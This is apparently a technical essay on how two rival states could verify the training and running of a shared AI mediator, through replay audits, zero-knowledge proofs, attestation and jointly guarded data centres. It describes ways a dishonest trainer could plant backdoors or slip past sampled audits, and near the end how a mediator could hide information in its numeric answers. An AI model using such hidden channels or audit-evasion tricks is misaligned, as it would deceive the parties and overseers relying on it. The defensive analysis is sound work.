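*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published in 2013. The two runs began in the same state and ended in different ones, so there must be a step that both began in the same state and finished in different ones. To find it in a run of 100,000 steps, a referee first asks both sides for their fingerprints after step 50,000. If the fingerprints match, the referee searches the second half, and if they differ, the first half. The referee then compares fingerprints at the middle of that half, and so on. Each comparison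 halves the number of remaining steps, so the referee needs at most 17 comparisons to find the step, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072.

Arun and colleagues changed this search because fingerprinting a large model after every step takes too long (about 15 seconds per fingerprint for a model with 8 billion parameters). In their system, Verde, each side sends a batch of fingerprints taken at wide intervals. The referee finds the first interval that ends in a disagreement, and the two sides re-run only that interval, taking fingerprints closer together. With 100 fingerprints per batch, searching 100,000 steps would take three rounds of this, and each side would repeat about 1% of its training.

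The referee doesn't have to recompute even the one step that remains. A training step is a long series of operations, mostly matrix multiplications, and each side lists the fingerprints of what went into and came out of every one. The referee looks for the first entry that differs:

- If the two sides performed different operations, the specification shows which was right.
- If they used different inputs, the honest side can prove that its input came from the agreed starting state or from an earlier operation.
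- If they agree on the operation and the inputs but not on the output, the referee does that one calculation.

Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The referee may not need the same kind of chip. NVIDIA's matrix units round numbers in their own way, but *Hawkeye* (2026) presents a method for reproducing their results exactly on an ordinary processor.

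If either side is honest, it always wins the dispute. If both are dishonest, the referee may accept a wrong result, and Arun and colleagues worry about finding enough computing companies that won't collude. Two hostile states are very unlikely to collude. They would also have little to fear from a biased referee, because any university could repeat the disputed multiplication and publish the answer.

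### Replaying a random sample

If A and B did decide to pretrain a model from scratch, replaying every step might cost too much, but they could replay a random sample. The trainer publishes commitments to the record of every step before it learns which steps the states will check. Each state should choose its own sample so that it doesn't depend on the other's honesty or on a shared lottery.

If a state replays each step with probability *p*, an altered step escapes with probability 1 − *p*. If the trainer altered *k* steps, they all escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of catching at least one is

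1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a state replays *p* = 1% of the steps, it has a 1% chance of catching a single altered step, a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100, and a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten altered steps, it would need to replay about 26% of the run. If only one step was altered, it would need to replay 95%.

Xia and colleagues point out that the steps after a bad one can still pass inspection, because each can be a correct calculation from a corrupted starting state. If the trainer alters only step 500 of 100,000, the other 99,999 will all pass, and the inspector can catch the change only by checking step 500.

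Besides the weights, each saved state also has to contain the running averages that training keeps for each weight, the position in the data and the state of the random number generator. An inspector who lacks any of these can't continue from the same point. Full states take up so much space that the trainer saves them only at intervals, so an inspector has to begin at the last one saved before the chosen step.

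Xia and colleagues tried to make sampling more efficient by focusing on suspicious steps, where the model's error jumped or its weights changed by an unusual amount. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the faulty steps had a learning rate four times too high. But when the fault was skipped updates, which looked ordinary in the record, the audit took 38% longer than with random sampling. A trainer planting a backdoor will also try to make the malicious steps look ordinary, so A and B should draw most of their sample at random.

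### What a single altered step can do

One altered step out of 100,000 might be harmless if the trainer only added bad examples to that step's batch. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents, and that many would easily fit in one batch, since Donaghy and colleagues used more than 1,100 passages in most of their training steps. But one ordinary step moves the weights only slightly, so a backdoor planted that way would probably be weak.

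But a dishonest trainer could secretly train a mediator that favours B, then record that model's weights as the result of step 90,000 instead of taking an ordinary step. It would carry out all the later steps honestly, so a state replaying 1% of the steps would miss the swap 99 times out of 100.

The weights would probably change by a suspicious amount at that step, so A and B should replay the steps with the largest recorded changes as well as the random sample. The trainer could respond by spreading the swap over 20 steps, which the random sample would catch only 18% of the time. A and B should also replay the end of the run in full, because the effects of tampering there have the least time to fade. Even with these additions, sampling is weaker than a full replay, and a clean 1% sample shouldn't much reassure a state that suspects deliberate sabotage.

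### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system for people who can't repeat a training run and may not see how it works. A program runs alongside the training and writes a record of each step, with fingerprints of the data and of the model's state before and after. Every record contains a fingerprint of the previous one, and the program signs it with a key that it then discards, so nobody can later edit, remove or insert a record undetected. The state at the end of each step must also match the state at the start of the next, which prevents the trainer from swapping the weights between steps.

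Fingerprinting billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program makes a "sketch" of them first. It multiplies each matrix of weights by a fixed, narrower random matrix and fingerprints the result. If the sketch has *l* numbers for each row of weights, a change to a row must alter at least *l* + 1 weights to leave the sketch the same, so a trainer can't hide a change to just a few weights. Once the trainer has committed to the result of a step, a random draw determines whether the program replays it. The verifier registers one attempt and counts an abandoned run as a failure, so that the trainer can't repeat the run until the draw is favourable.

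The record also contains fingerprints of short, overlapping passages of the training text. B could use them to check that the text includes its own examples (an inclusion query), and A could check that it excludes a particular collection of B's press releases (an exclusion query). The fingerprints match only exact wording, so A's check would miss a paraphrased press release.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, replaying 1% of the steps. Training the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long as it would have without the checks and used at most 1.11 times the memory. These figures are for the favourable case, in which the chips spend a good deal of time waiting for each other and can do the extra work while they wait.

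In the reported tests, the system almost always detected when enough text had been added, removed or replaced to poison a model. But the changes were spread evenly through the training, which gave the random replays many chances to find one. A trainer who puts all the changes into one step still has about a 99% chance of escaping detection.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker still. When the program replays a step, it compares the sketches but checks only one randomly chosen weight exactly. Suppose the sketch is a tenth of the size of the weights, and the trainer alters weights throughout the model without changing the sketch. The proof then guarantees only about a 0.1% chance of catching the change in any one step, and far less for a change confined to a few rows. The sketch seems to do better in practice. Liu and Sharma used an optimiser to search for harmful changes that would leave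 it intact, and the system detected every one they report.

A and B would have more reason to worry about the program than about the sketch, because the program runs on the trainer's computer.

 

Anyone who extracted its keys could sign a false record. In the practical version, Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program, scrambling it so that the trainer can run it but can't work out or change what it does. They assume that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour, copy out its code or modify it without spoiling the record. That may be reasonable for the public leaderboard of research models they built, but it is a lot to assume about a state's intelligence service. In 2004, cryptographers broke a well-known scrambled version of the AES cipher, about two years after its designers presented it.

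Liu and Sharma say that a cryptographic proof could replace the obfuscated program, but would be slower. A and B have a simpler option because they are allowed to see everything. They can keep the chained record, replay the sampled steps on their own machines and compare the complete states, so they need neither the obfuscated program nor the sketch.

### Allowing for small differences

Earlier schemes allowed approximate matches. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer logs its data batches and intermediate weights. A verifier replays the stretches where the weights changed most and accepts the run if the results are close enough. In 2023, the same researchers, joined by Fang, demonstrated many practical attacks on proof-of-learning, as Arun and colleagues note.

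Shavit made a related proposal in 2023 for agreements that limit large training runs. Scher and Thiergart cite it for the idea that a verifier could re-run part of the declared work. Shavit also helped develop a test called proof-of-training-data, which checks whether a model has briefly memorised the examples it has just seen. Liu and Sharma object that the test can show that the trainer used the listed examples, but can't rule out that it added others, which is the main worry for A and B.

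Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, set the tolerance more carefully. They ran the same honest training on ten types of graphics chip and measured how much the gradients differed. (A gradient specifies which way, and how strongly, to adjust each weight.) They set the tolerance at three times those differences. The trainer commits to its saved states, a random draw selects some of the intervals between them, and a committee replays those intervals and votes. They estimate that with five committee members replaying 5% of the intervals, the whole system needs 14.3% more computation than unchecked training.

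OVIG was tested against a simulated trainer who pushes a language model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as each check allows. With no check, the attack succeeded 86% of the time, and proof-of-training-data did not reduce that rate. A distance test in the style of proof-of-learning stopped the attack when it examined every step separately, but the attack succeeded every time when the test examined intervals of 2,000 steps. OVIG's limit stopped the attack at both interval lengths.

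That perfect score applies only to intervals that the committee replays. If the trainer tampers with a single interval and the committee replays 5% of them, the trainer has a 95% chance of getting away with it. Su and colleagues therefore require a deposit, which the trainer loses if the committee catches it. By their formula, with a 5% chance of detection and a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the deposit has to be about 21 times what the cheating is worth, less the trainer's fee. That could deter a cloud company that wants to save on electricity, but it seems unlikely to deter a state that stands to gain a river.

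The committee also needs an honest majority. If A and B each appointed two of the five members, the fifth would decide every disputed vote, so the states would again need a neutral person they both trust. It would be better to let either state demand an exact replay of any interval it doubts. OVIG makes more sense where the parties can't agree on hardware or where repeatable arithmetic is impractical, but A and B can agree on hardware and use repeatable arithmetic to fine-tune a mediator.

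### What a matching replay leaves open

A replay can match exactly even when the training data is bad. If B hid 250 harmful examples in its agreed contribution and A's reviewers missed them, every replay will reproduce the same backdoor, bit for bit. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude this kind of poisoning from what their audit can catch. A replay would not reveal a slant in the starting model either. But if the replay matches and the mediator later turns out to favour B, A knows the cause must be in the starting model or in the files and rules that both states approved.

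A different training record might also lead to the same weights. A training step typically averages the adjustments from all the examples in a batch, so two different batches with the same average would change the weights identically. A match therefore shows that the agreed training would produce these weights, but not that the trainer actually carried it out. This makes no practical difference for the fine-tuning, because A and B fixed the data, the order and the seed in advance, so a match means the mediator is identical to the one they agreed to make.

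If the developer of the starting model publishes its data and logs only after training, it has had time to look for an innocent-looking record that fits a tampered model. Finding a record that reproduces every saved state exactly would probably be extremely hard, but it is easier if the verifier accepts approximate matches. A and B should therefore prefer a developer who published fingerprints of the data before training began and of the model as training went along.

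## Zero-knowledge proofs for training that must stay secret

Replay takes less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but it requires A and B to both hold every file. They can't if B wants the mediator to learn from confidential case files, such as settlements with its own farming districts, which show how little water each district accepted. They also can't if the best starting model belongs to a company that keeps its weights secret. In either case, A needs evidence about a training run it can't repeat.

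A zero-knowledge proof can provide that evidence. It shows that somebody carried out a stated computation correctly, and it reveals nothing else about the secret inputs. (Researchers have adapted the idea to the inspection of nuclear warheads.)

The proof hides the inputs from the state that checks it, but not from the trainer, who has to see them to do the training. If both states contribute secret files, they need a trainer they both trust to keep the files secret, even if they don't trust it to follow the specification. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) discusses a similar problem, in which hospitals want to train a diagnostic model on patient records they can't share. In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model. The records never leave the hospital, but a dishonest participant can still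 plant a backdoor in the model.

### How the proof works

The fingerprints that A and B have used so far bind the trainer to a file, but checking a fingerprint requires the whole file. Zero-knowledge proofs use a more flexible commitment, which lets the trainer lock in a table of numbers, such as a matrix of weights, and later prove one narrow fact about it while keeping the rest hidden.

Training consists mostly of multiplying matrices, and every entry in the result is a sum of products. Suppose the hidden numbers are (3, 5) and (2, 4), and the trainer claims that 3×2 + 5×4 = 26. Draw a line through each pair, so that its height is the first number at *x* = 0 and the second at *x* = 1. The lines are 3 + 2*x* and 2 + 2*x*, and multiplying them gives the curve 6 + 10*x* + 4*x*². The check then has three steps:

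1. The trainer sends the curve. The inspector confirms that its heights at 0 and 1, which are 6 and 20, add up to 26.
2. The inspector picks a random *x*, say 10, where the height of the curve is 506.
3. The trainer uses its commitments to prove that the two hidden lines have heights of 23 and 22 at that point. Since 23 × 22 = 506, the claim passes.

A trainer who claimed 27 would have to send a different curve, such as 6 + 11*x* + 4*x*². Its height at *x* = 10 is 516, while the committed lines give 506. Two different curves of this type meet at no more than two points, and real systems pick *x* from roughly 2²⁵⁵ values, so a false claim has practically no chance of passing. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products needs only 12 rounds. Cryptographers call this the sumcheck protocol. Random masks stop the exchange from leaking the hidden numbers.

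Some operations in a language model, such as exponentials, are not sums of products. For these, a public table lists every allowed input with its correct output, and the trainer proves that each pair it used appears in the table. The inspector should build the table, because a trainer who supplied it could change the operation.

The method works on whole numbers, so the trainer has to round the model's weights and calculations first. Allen and colleagues warn that the rounded model can give different answers from the original. A and B should therefore use the rounded model as their mediator, because that is the model the proof covers.

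### Proving the training and proving a score

"Proof of training" can mean a proof that the weights came from a specified training process, or a proof that they achieve a stated score on questions the inspector chose after the trainer had fixed the weights. Only the first concerns how the mediator was trained. A trainer who slipped in extra examples from B could not give the first proof, but might still truthfully prove a good score.

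### The cost of proving every step

In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system for proving that fine-tuning was done correctly, and they have since renamed it VeriLoRA. It covers LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that leaves the starting model unchanged and trains small matrices added to it. For each training step, the trainer proves that it ran the model on the example correctly, calculated the right adjustments and applied them. The starting weights, the added matrices and the training examples stay hidden.

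On one data-centre processor, proving a training step on a single example took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving one pass through the states' 10,000 examples, one example per step, would take 14 to 29 days. Making the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. If all of that work had to be repeated at every step, the total would be 32 to 93 days.

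Two governments could afford these proofs. The trainer can prove each step separately if it has saved the added matrices from before and after that step, so 100 processors would finish all the proofs in a day at most. Checking one proof took less than four seconds, so checking the whole run would take 5 to 10 hours.

The time per training step also depends on the length of the examples. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, ran VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model and needed 38 seconds per step for texts of 64 tokens but 253 seconds for texts of 2,048 tokens, which is closer to the length of a real case file. They estimate a slowdown of 5,000 to 11,100 times, well above the estimate in the original paper, which Wang also worked on. They also list a newer system whose developers report 17 to 31 seconds per step but do not give the size of the model.

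These proofs are slow partly because they use numbers about 256 bits long, while AI chips are built for 8 or 16 bits. They also have to cover every intermediate result. Proving one step on the 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fits on one processor only because the software processes the layers one at a time.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system from 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image network with only 10 million parameters. Proofs have improved so much since then that Kaizen's figures are a poor guide to the time A and B would need now.

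The states would still have to extend VeriLoRA. Its proofs do not cover how the protocol picks the examples for each step, so A and B would need a further proof that every example came from the committed files, in the order set by the jointly drawn seed. They would also have to check, as in Training Witnesses, that each step starts where the previous one ended.

### What secret files can hide

Like a replay, a proof of training would not reveal a backdoor hidden in B's examples, and A could no longer read or remove them. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) note in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* that research on proofs of training generally assumes that someone has already authenticated the data.

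A could ask for proofs about the files themselves. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, a system in which the trainer commits to the data and the weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the committed data and a proof that the result is correct. A could ask how many of B's files mention acre-feet, or whether every case appears a second time with the states' names swapped. But A would find only the triggers it thought to ask about.

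A secret starting model can also hide a bias or a backdoor, and may be less capable than its size suggests. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which someone chooses a large model's weights so that it does only the work of a much smaller one, yet the proof of its answers still passes.

Training on B's files may also expose them, because models sometimes memorise examples and repeat them. A might extract some of the files by questioning the finished mediator. B would usually do better to keep its case files out of the training and give them to the mediator as part of its confidential submission. The mediator would still read them, but they could not alter its weights.

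### Scoring a hidden model with zkLLMPoT

If a company won't reveal the mediator's weights, A and B can at least ask for proof of how the mediator performs. Liang and colleagues published a system for this, zkLLMPoT, in October 2026. Applied to the river mediator, it would work like this:

1. A and B agree on a scoring rule and a range of acceptable scores. The trainer turns the rule and the model's layout into a fixed list of calculations.
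2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. Only then do A and B choose the test texts and send them to the trainer, who can no longer tune the mediator to them.
4. The trainer runs the mediator on the texts, then commits to the score and to the numbers that each layer passes to the next.
5. The trainer works backwards from the score. At each layer, a random check turns a claim about the layer's output into one claim about its input and another about its weights.
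6. A and B confirm that the claim about each layer's input is exactly the claim that the trainer proves next, about the output of the layer before.
7. They check the remaining claims against the commitments and the test texts, rebuild the lookup tables and see whether the score is in the agreed range.

The reported proving time for a 512-token text is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. The trainer also has to commit to the weights once, which would take about half an hour for the largest model.

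Liang and colleagues estimated those proving times by timing the main operations separately on made-up numbers, then adding up the results according to each model's dimensions. A complete proof for a real mediator could well take longer.

Despite its title, *zkLLMPoT: Efficient Zero Knowledge Proof of Training for Large Language Models* does not prove the training. The proof would still be valid if B's intelligence service had supplied the weights. Leaving out the training keeps the proof's computation low, because it doesn't grow with the number of training steps.

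Tan and colleagues made a similar trade-off. They estimated that proving every step of 150 passes through the data would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years, for an image network of the type used with Kaizen. Proving one property of the finished network, how stable its error remains under a series of small changes to its weights, would take 89 minutes. Checking this property flagged networks with backdoors that ordinary accuracy tests missed, but this method also requires authenticated training data.

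### Expressing equal treatment of A and B

One of the scores that zkLLMPoT can prove is a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average error on two sets of cases:

gap = *L*(*S*₁) − *L*(*S*₂)

Suppose states A and B invent 200 disputes in which A has the stronger claim, and agree on the right award in each. These disputes form *S*₁. *S*₂ contains the same disputes with the names swapped, so B has the stronger claim. The error *L* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the mediator gives to the agreed award. If *p* is always 40% in *S*₁ and 30% in *S*₂, the errors are 0.916 and 1.204, and the gap is −0.288. A mediator that treated the two states alike would have a gap near zero, so this one would fail if the agreed range were −0.05 to 0.05. With a 13-billion-parameter model and texts of up to 512 tokens, proving all 400 scores would take about 15 hours on one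 processor.

However, a mediator that favours A in droughts and B in floods might have an average gap of zero. The states could adjust the scoring rule to measure a separate gap for each kind of dispute, but they would also need trial runs to set a sensible range. Even then, the test only measures the probability the mediator assigns to awards that the states supply, and it may propose a different award after reasoning through a case. The test would also miss a backdoor if none of the 400 texts contained its trigger.

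The score can also leak secrets. Liang and colleagues suggest checking whether a model has memorised a text by measuring its error on that text, since an unusually low error is a warning sign. A could use the same test to find out whether a particular document is among B's confidential files. The agreement should therefore limit what is released to one pass or fail result for a large set of texts.

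### Proving the grades

A company might also offer a secret reward model to grade the mediator's answers during training. A and B would then worry that the company could switch models halfway through, or attach one answer's grade to another answer. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves each grade came from the reward model the company committed to and ties the grade to a particular request. When the researchers altered details such as the request or the model's identity, the system rejected every altered version. For comparison, they also tested an ordinary proof of the calculation wrapped in a second proof, which still passed after the changes.

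For reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, making a proof took 50 to 206 seconds and checking one took 2 to 5 seconds. Proving the grades of 10,000 answers would occupy one processor for 6 to 24 days. Rounding also changed some results. The rounded model ranked pairs of answers the same way as the original 93.5% to 99% of the time, so the states should agree on the rounded version before training starts.

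The proof doesn't show that the reward model is well trained or unbiased, so a reward model that favours B could still produce 10,000 valid proofs. The proof also begins only after the software has converted the text into numbers, so it can't establish that those numbers represent the answer the mediator wrote.

### If the cryptography fails

VeriLoRA and zkLLMPoT both build their commitments from elliptic curves. They assume that nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem, which means finding how many times you must add one point on the curve to itself to reach another. Anyone who could solve it could open one commitment to two different sets of weights, and so prove false statements.

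zkLLMPoT uses random masks to make a commitment look the same whatever it contains, so even unlimited computing power would not reveal the weights from it. VeriLoRA's secrecy, however, depends on the discrete logarithm problem staying hard, so a breakthrough in solving it could expose B's case files long after the mediation. That would be worse than a breakthrough that only allowed forgery, because a proof that A accepted before forgery was possible would still be good evidence.

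Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so nobody can tell from the statement whether the weaknesses affect any of these proof systems. They added that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. But those standards cover key exchange and digital signatures, not zero-knowledge proofs.

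A and B have more reason to worry than most users, because one of them might learn of a weakness before the other. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American labs are not the only ones doing this research. If B's scientists secretly broke the cryptographic commitments, B could help a trainer forge a proof that A would accept.

Commitments built from hash functions avoid elliptic curves, and Xia and colleagues call them plausibly safe against quantum computers. In their test on one block of a language model, the hash-based proof was about seven times larger but took a third less time to produce. The two versions also used different kinds of arithmetic, which may explain some of the difference. They found no hash-based system that could prove a whole large language model.

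Faulty software could break a proof even if the mathematics is sound. Xia and colleagues found that in one reworked program for proving a language model's answers, they could change the weights and the proof would still pass, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim. Each state should therefore write its own checking program and test it on deliberately false proofs. The trainer could also leave a sealed copy of the secret files and the training record in a vault that needs a key from each state. If either state later lost confidence in the proof, a team both accepted could open the vault and replay the training.

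## Jointly guarded facilities and proof of which model is running

Each state can repeat the mediator's training at home, but not the mediation itself, because A would need B's confidential submission, including the smallest share B would accept. So the states need another way to know that the model reading their submissions is the one they certified. One option is to build and guard the machine together.

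### Secure joint construction

In 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai described an abstract version of this idea, which he called secure joint construction. He imagined two AIs that want a binding deal but have no court to enforce it. They bargain until they agree on a program, then build a new machine to run it while each watches the construction. They then hand all their resources to the new machine and shut down. Dai adapted the idea from a proposal by Tim Freeman, in which an AI proves what its code is by rebuilding itself from scratch while another AI watches.

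Others in the discussion objected that one AI has to hand over its resources first, and the other could then keep its own. Dai answered that the AIs could program the joint machine to act exactly as the first AI would have acted alone if the second holds back. The first AI would then lose nothing by going ahead.

Another objection was that the two AIs still have to agree on a program and might agree on a bad one. Dai accepted this, because he wanted to replace courts, not bargaining. The participants worked out that such a machine can enforce any outcome that gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself regardless of what the other did. If A could guarantee itself 45% of the river and B 40%, the machine could enforce any division that gives A between 45% and 60%. The fair proposal of 52% and the slanted one of 55% both fall in that range, so joint construction doesn't determine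 which one the states should choose.

One participant also doubted that the parties could supervise the construction at an acceptable cost, or at all if they were far apart. Dai replied that he was assuming the necessary technology. A and B can ignore the handover problem because their mediator only makes proposals and each state keeps control of its own dams and canals, but they still need a practical way to watch a computer being built.

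### A shared data centre

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a "neutral mutually verified data center" that rivals build, maintain and guard together, preferably in a country aligned with neither. Nothing goes in or out unless both agree. A small version for the river mediator might work like this:

1. The states buy 20 identical servers from ordinary stock. Each picks five at random to take apart, and the other ten go into the room.
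2. Both inspect the building and the wiring, then install cameras, seals and door monitors. Nobody enters without an escort from the other state.
3. The room has no outside network connection. Couriers bring in encrypted files, and different couriers bring the keys.
4. A run starts only when both states have signed for it.

If B had tampered with one of the 20 servers, A and B would have a 50% chance of taking that one apart, and they might still miss a change inside a chip.

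To start a run, the states write a list of fingerprints covering the starting model, data, code, seed and settings. Each signs the list with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. Two small controllers, one built by each state, check both signatures and compare the list with the files on the server. Each controller then releases one of the two keys that the server needs to decrypt the files. If B's controller were rigged, it still couldn't start a run without the key from A's controller.

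Checking signatures is a simple enough job for very minimal hardware, even when the signed program is complicated, as Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, points out. (Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.)

When the run ends, the server can encrypt the new weights with a key from each state, so that neither can take a usable copy alone. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might also keep the right to wipe the machines if it fears an attack. Wiping them could be expensive in a large AI project, but A and B could cheaply retrain a mediator whose files they both hold.

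### How soon states could build one

Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start immediately, and that states could verify rules about AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The main obstacle is security. Some of the problems have no published robust solution, and they know of no civilian AI data centre that people believe could withstand a serious attack by a capable state.

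In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say that somebody still has to build the small "trusted clusters" that both sides would secure. They expect that a determined state could get around most technical checks until the research is much more advanced. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop new monitoring features for AI chips, then another four years for enough chips with those features to come into use.

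*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an article by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two testing projects under way in 2026. Amodo is building a pilot that recomputes a model's work on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the verification equipment and publishes the results, including the failures.

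Most of these estimates concern rivals who want to oversee thousands of chips. A and B need only one room with a few servers and don't have to wait for new chips to spread around the world, so they could probably equip it much sooner. But one room isn't proportionally easier to secure, because B's intelligence service could spend as much on breaking into it as on breaking into a hundred.

### How attestation works

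Guards can see that nobody has replaced a server, but they can't see which weights it has loaded. Attestation fills this gap with a signed statement from the hardware about the software and weights it is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out the general scheme. For the mediator, it would go roughly as follows:

1. When the server starts, a small program fixed in the hardware takes a fingerprint of the next piece of software before running it. That piece fingerprints the one after it, and so on. No piece can alter the record of its own fingerprint.
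2. The last program in the chain fingerprints the mediator's weights, instructions and document library as it loads them.
3. Each state sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The processor puts the fingerprints and the random numbers into a report and signs it with a private key that should never leave the hardware.
5. Each state checks that the manufacturer has vouched for the key, then compares the fingerprints with the agreed list.
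6. If everything matches, each state releases its key for decrypting the weights and sends its submission.

The states have to add the second step themselves, because the usual start-up measurement would miss weights that the server loads later from a disk. According to *C8s* (2026), a paper on running protected software in data centres, that measurement covers the firmware, the core of the operating system, the initial files and the user software.

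The mediator runs mostly on graphics chips, so the parties also need proof of those chips' state. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the main processor and the graphics chip each produce a signed report. The connection between them is encrypted, and the graphics chip releases the keys for a session only after the reports pass verification. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) also calls for AI chips to check each other's identity before they exchange data.

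### Whom both states have to trust

Both states have to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and whoever holds the keys used to certify individual chips. A dishonest designer or factory could build in a hidden way to change the reports, and a dishonest key holder could certify a fake chip that signs any report. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is very hard to detect even with an electron microscope.

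Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which make the hardware in most of these systems, are all American. If A is an American ally and B is not, B has to trust a company that answers to its rival's ally. Cankaya doubts that rival states will trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone the suppliers' own. Nuclear inspectors have had the same trouble trusting each other's electronics.

The hardware has also failed when its makers were honest. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that attacks such as TEE.fail and Battering RAM, both published in 2025, let someone with physical access read memory that the processor is meant to protect. On some Intel systems they also expose the signing key, so the attacker can forge reports. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a September attack on Intel and AMD systems that requires control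 of the server and the ability to attach a device to its memory. Two months later, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported that dishonest operators of AMD servers could read protected data. One of those attacks also let them change memory and forge reports.

A genuine attestation report can also mislead. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a common way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection. It found that an attacker could let a user check an honest server, then divert the user's data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven methods of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

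These failures suggest that A and B should use attestation inside a guarded room rather than rely on it from a distance. *PAL*M* (2026), which presents a system for attesting properties of large models, does not cover physical attacks, but guards can protect against many of them. The states can prevent diversion by recording the server's public key during a joint inspection and encrypting their submissions to that key. Guards are less help against a dishonest operator, so both states should have to approve the software that manages the server and every administrator command.

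### Hardware guarantees and the retrofit design

Two proposals aim to reduce this dependence on chip makers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that protects it from tampering. The processor would monitor the chip and could verify or enforce a rule, such as loading only weights with a particular fingerprint. The whole design would be open source, so each state could examine it.

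*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that rivals that can't agree on one guarantee processor could install two, one made by each side. The device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. If one side built a secret weakness into its own processor, the other side's would still block any attempt to use it. The two sides could also put one side's enclosure inside the other's.

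Cankaya's retrofit design avoids the need for any chip that both sides trust. The parts that both must trust are simple physical ones, such as an optical splitter, which can be just two glass fibres fused together. It copies the light passing through a cable, and either state can inspect it under a microscope. Applied to the mediator, the design would work like this:

1. Splitters copy everything that enters or leaves the mediator's server. A simple device called a network tap fingerprints the copy and sends out only the fingerprints.
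2. Later, either state chooses a fingerprint to check. The original data goes into a sealed room that contains a computer from each state.
3. Each computer confirms that the data matches the fingerprint, runs the certified mediator again on the recorded input, and compares the result with the recorded output.
4. If the two computers agree, their verdict leaves through another splitter, so both states see exactly what came out.

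Cankaya wrote this for a data centre that one state owns, and that state keeps the original data. Neither A nor B can keep the mediator's data, because it includes the other's submission. The data would have to stay in the guarded room, encrypted with a key from each state.

The retrofit should be much quicker to build than the guarantee processor. Cankaya wants a system that states can install within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a similar device for the cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. Ansari says the guarantee processor still needs research. If everything passes through it, it becomes a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the AI chip. However, it could block a forbidden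 run before it starts, whereas the retrofit finds the run afterwards.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report, also covers versions added to existing hardware, so the distinction isn't absolute. Still, the retrofit suits A and B better because they have only one site to watch and their two controllers can already block a run that lacks a signature. Guarantee processors make more sense for an agreement that covers thousands of chips in several countries.

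The retrofit is a working draft, and Cankaya invites specialists to point out its mistakes. Neither design can prevent the mediator from hiding a message in a legitimate answer. If the mediator can propose any share from 0% to 100% in steps of 0.1 percentage points, it has 1,001 possible answers, enough to carry about ten bits of information. A mediator loyal to A could use the last digit to hint at how little B would accept. The states can reduce the leak by requiring whole percentages and fixed wording, but they can't eliminate it.

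### Keeping the certified mediator unchanged

Certifying the weights is not enough, because the mediator's behaviour also depends on what it reads and on the software around it.

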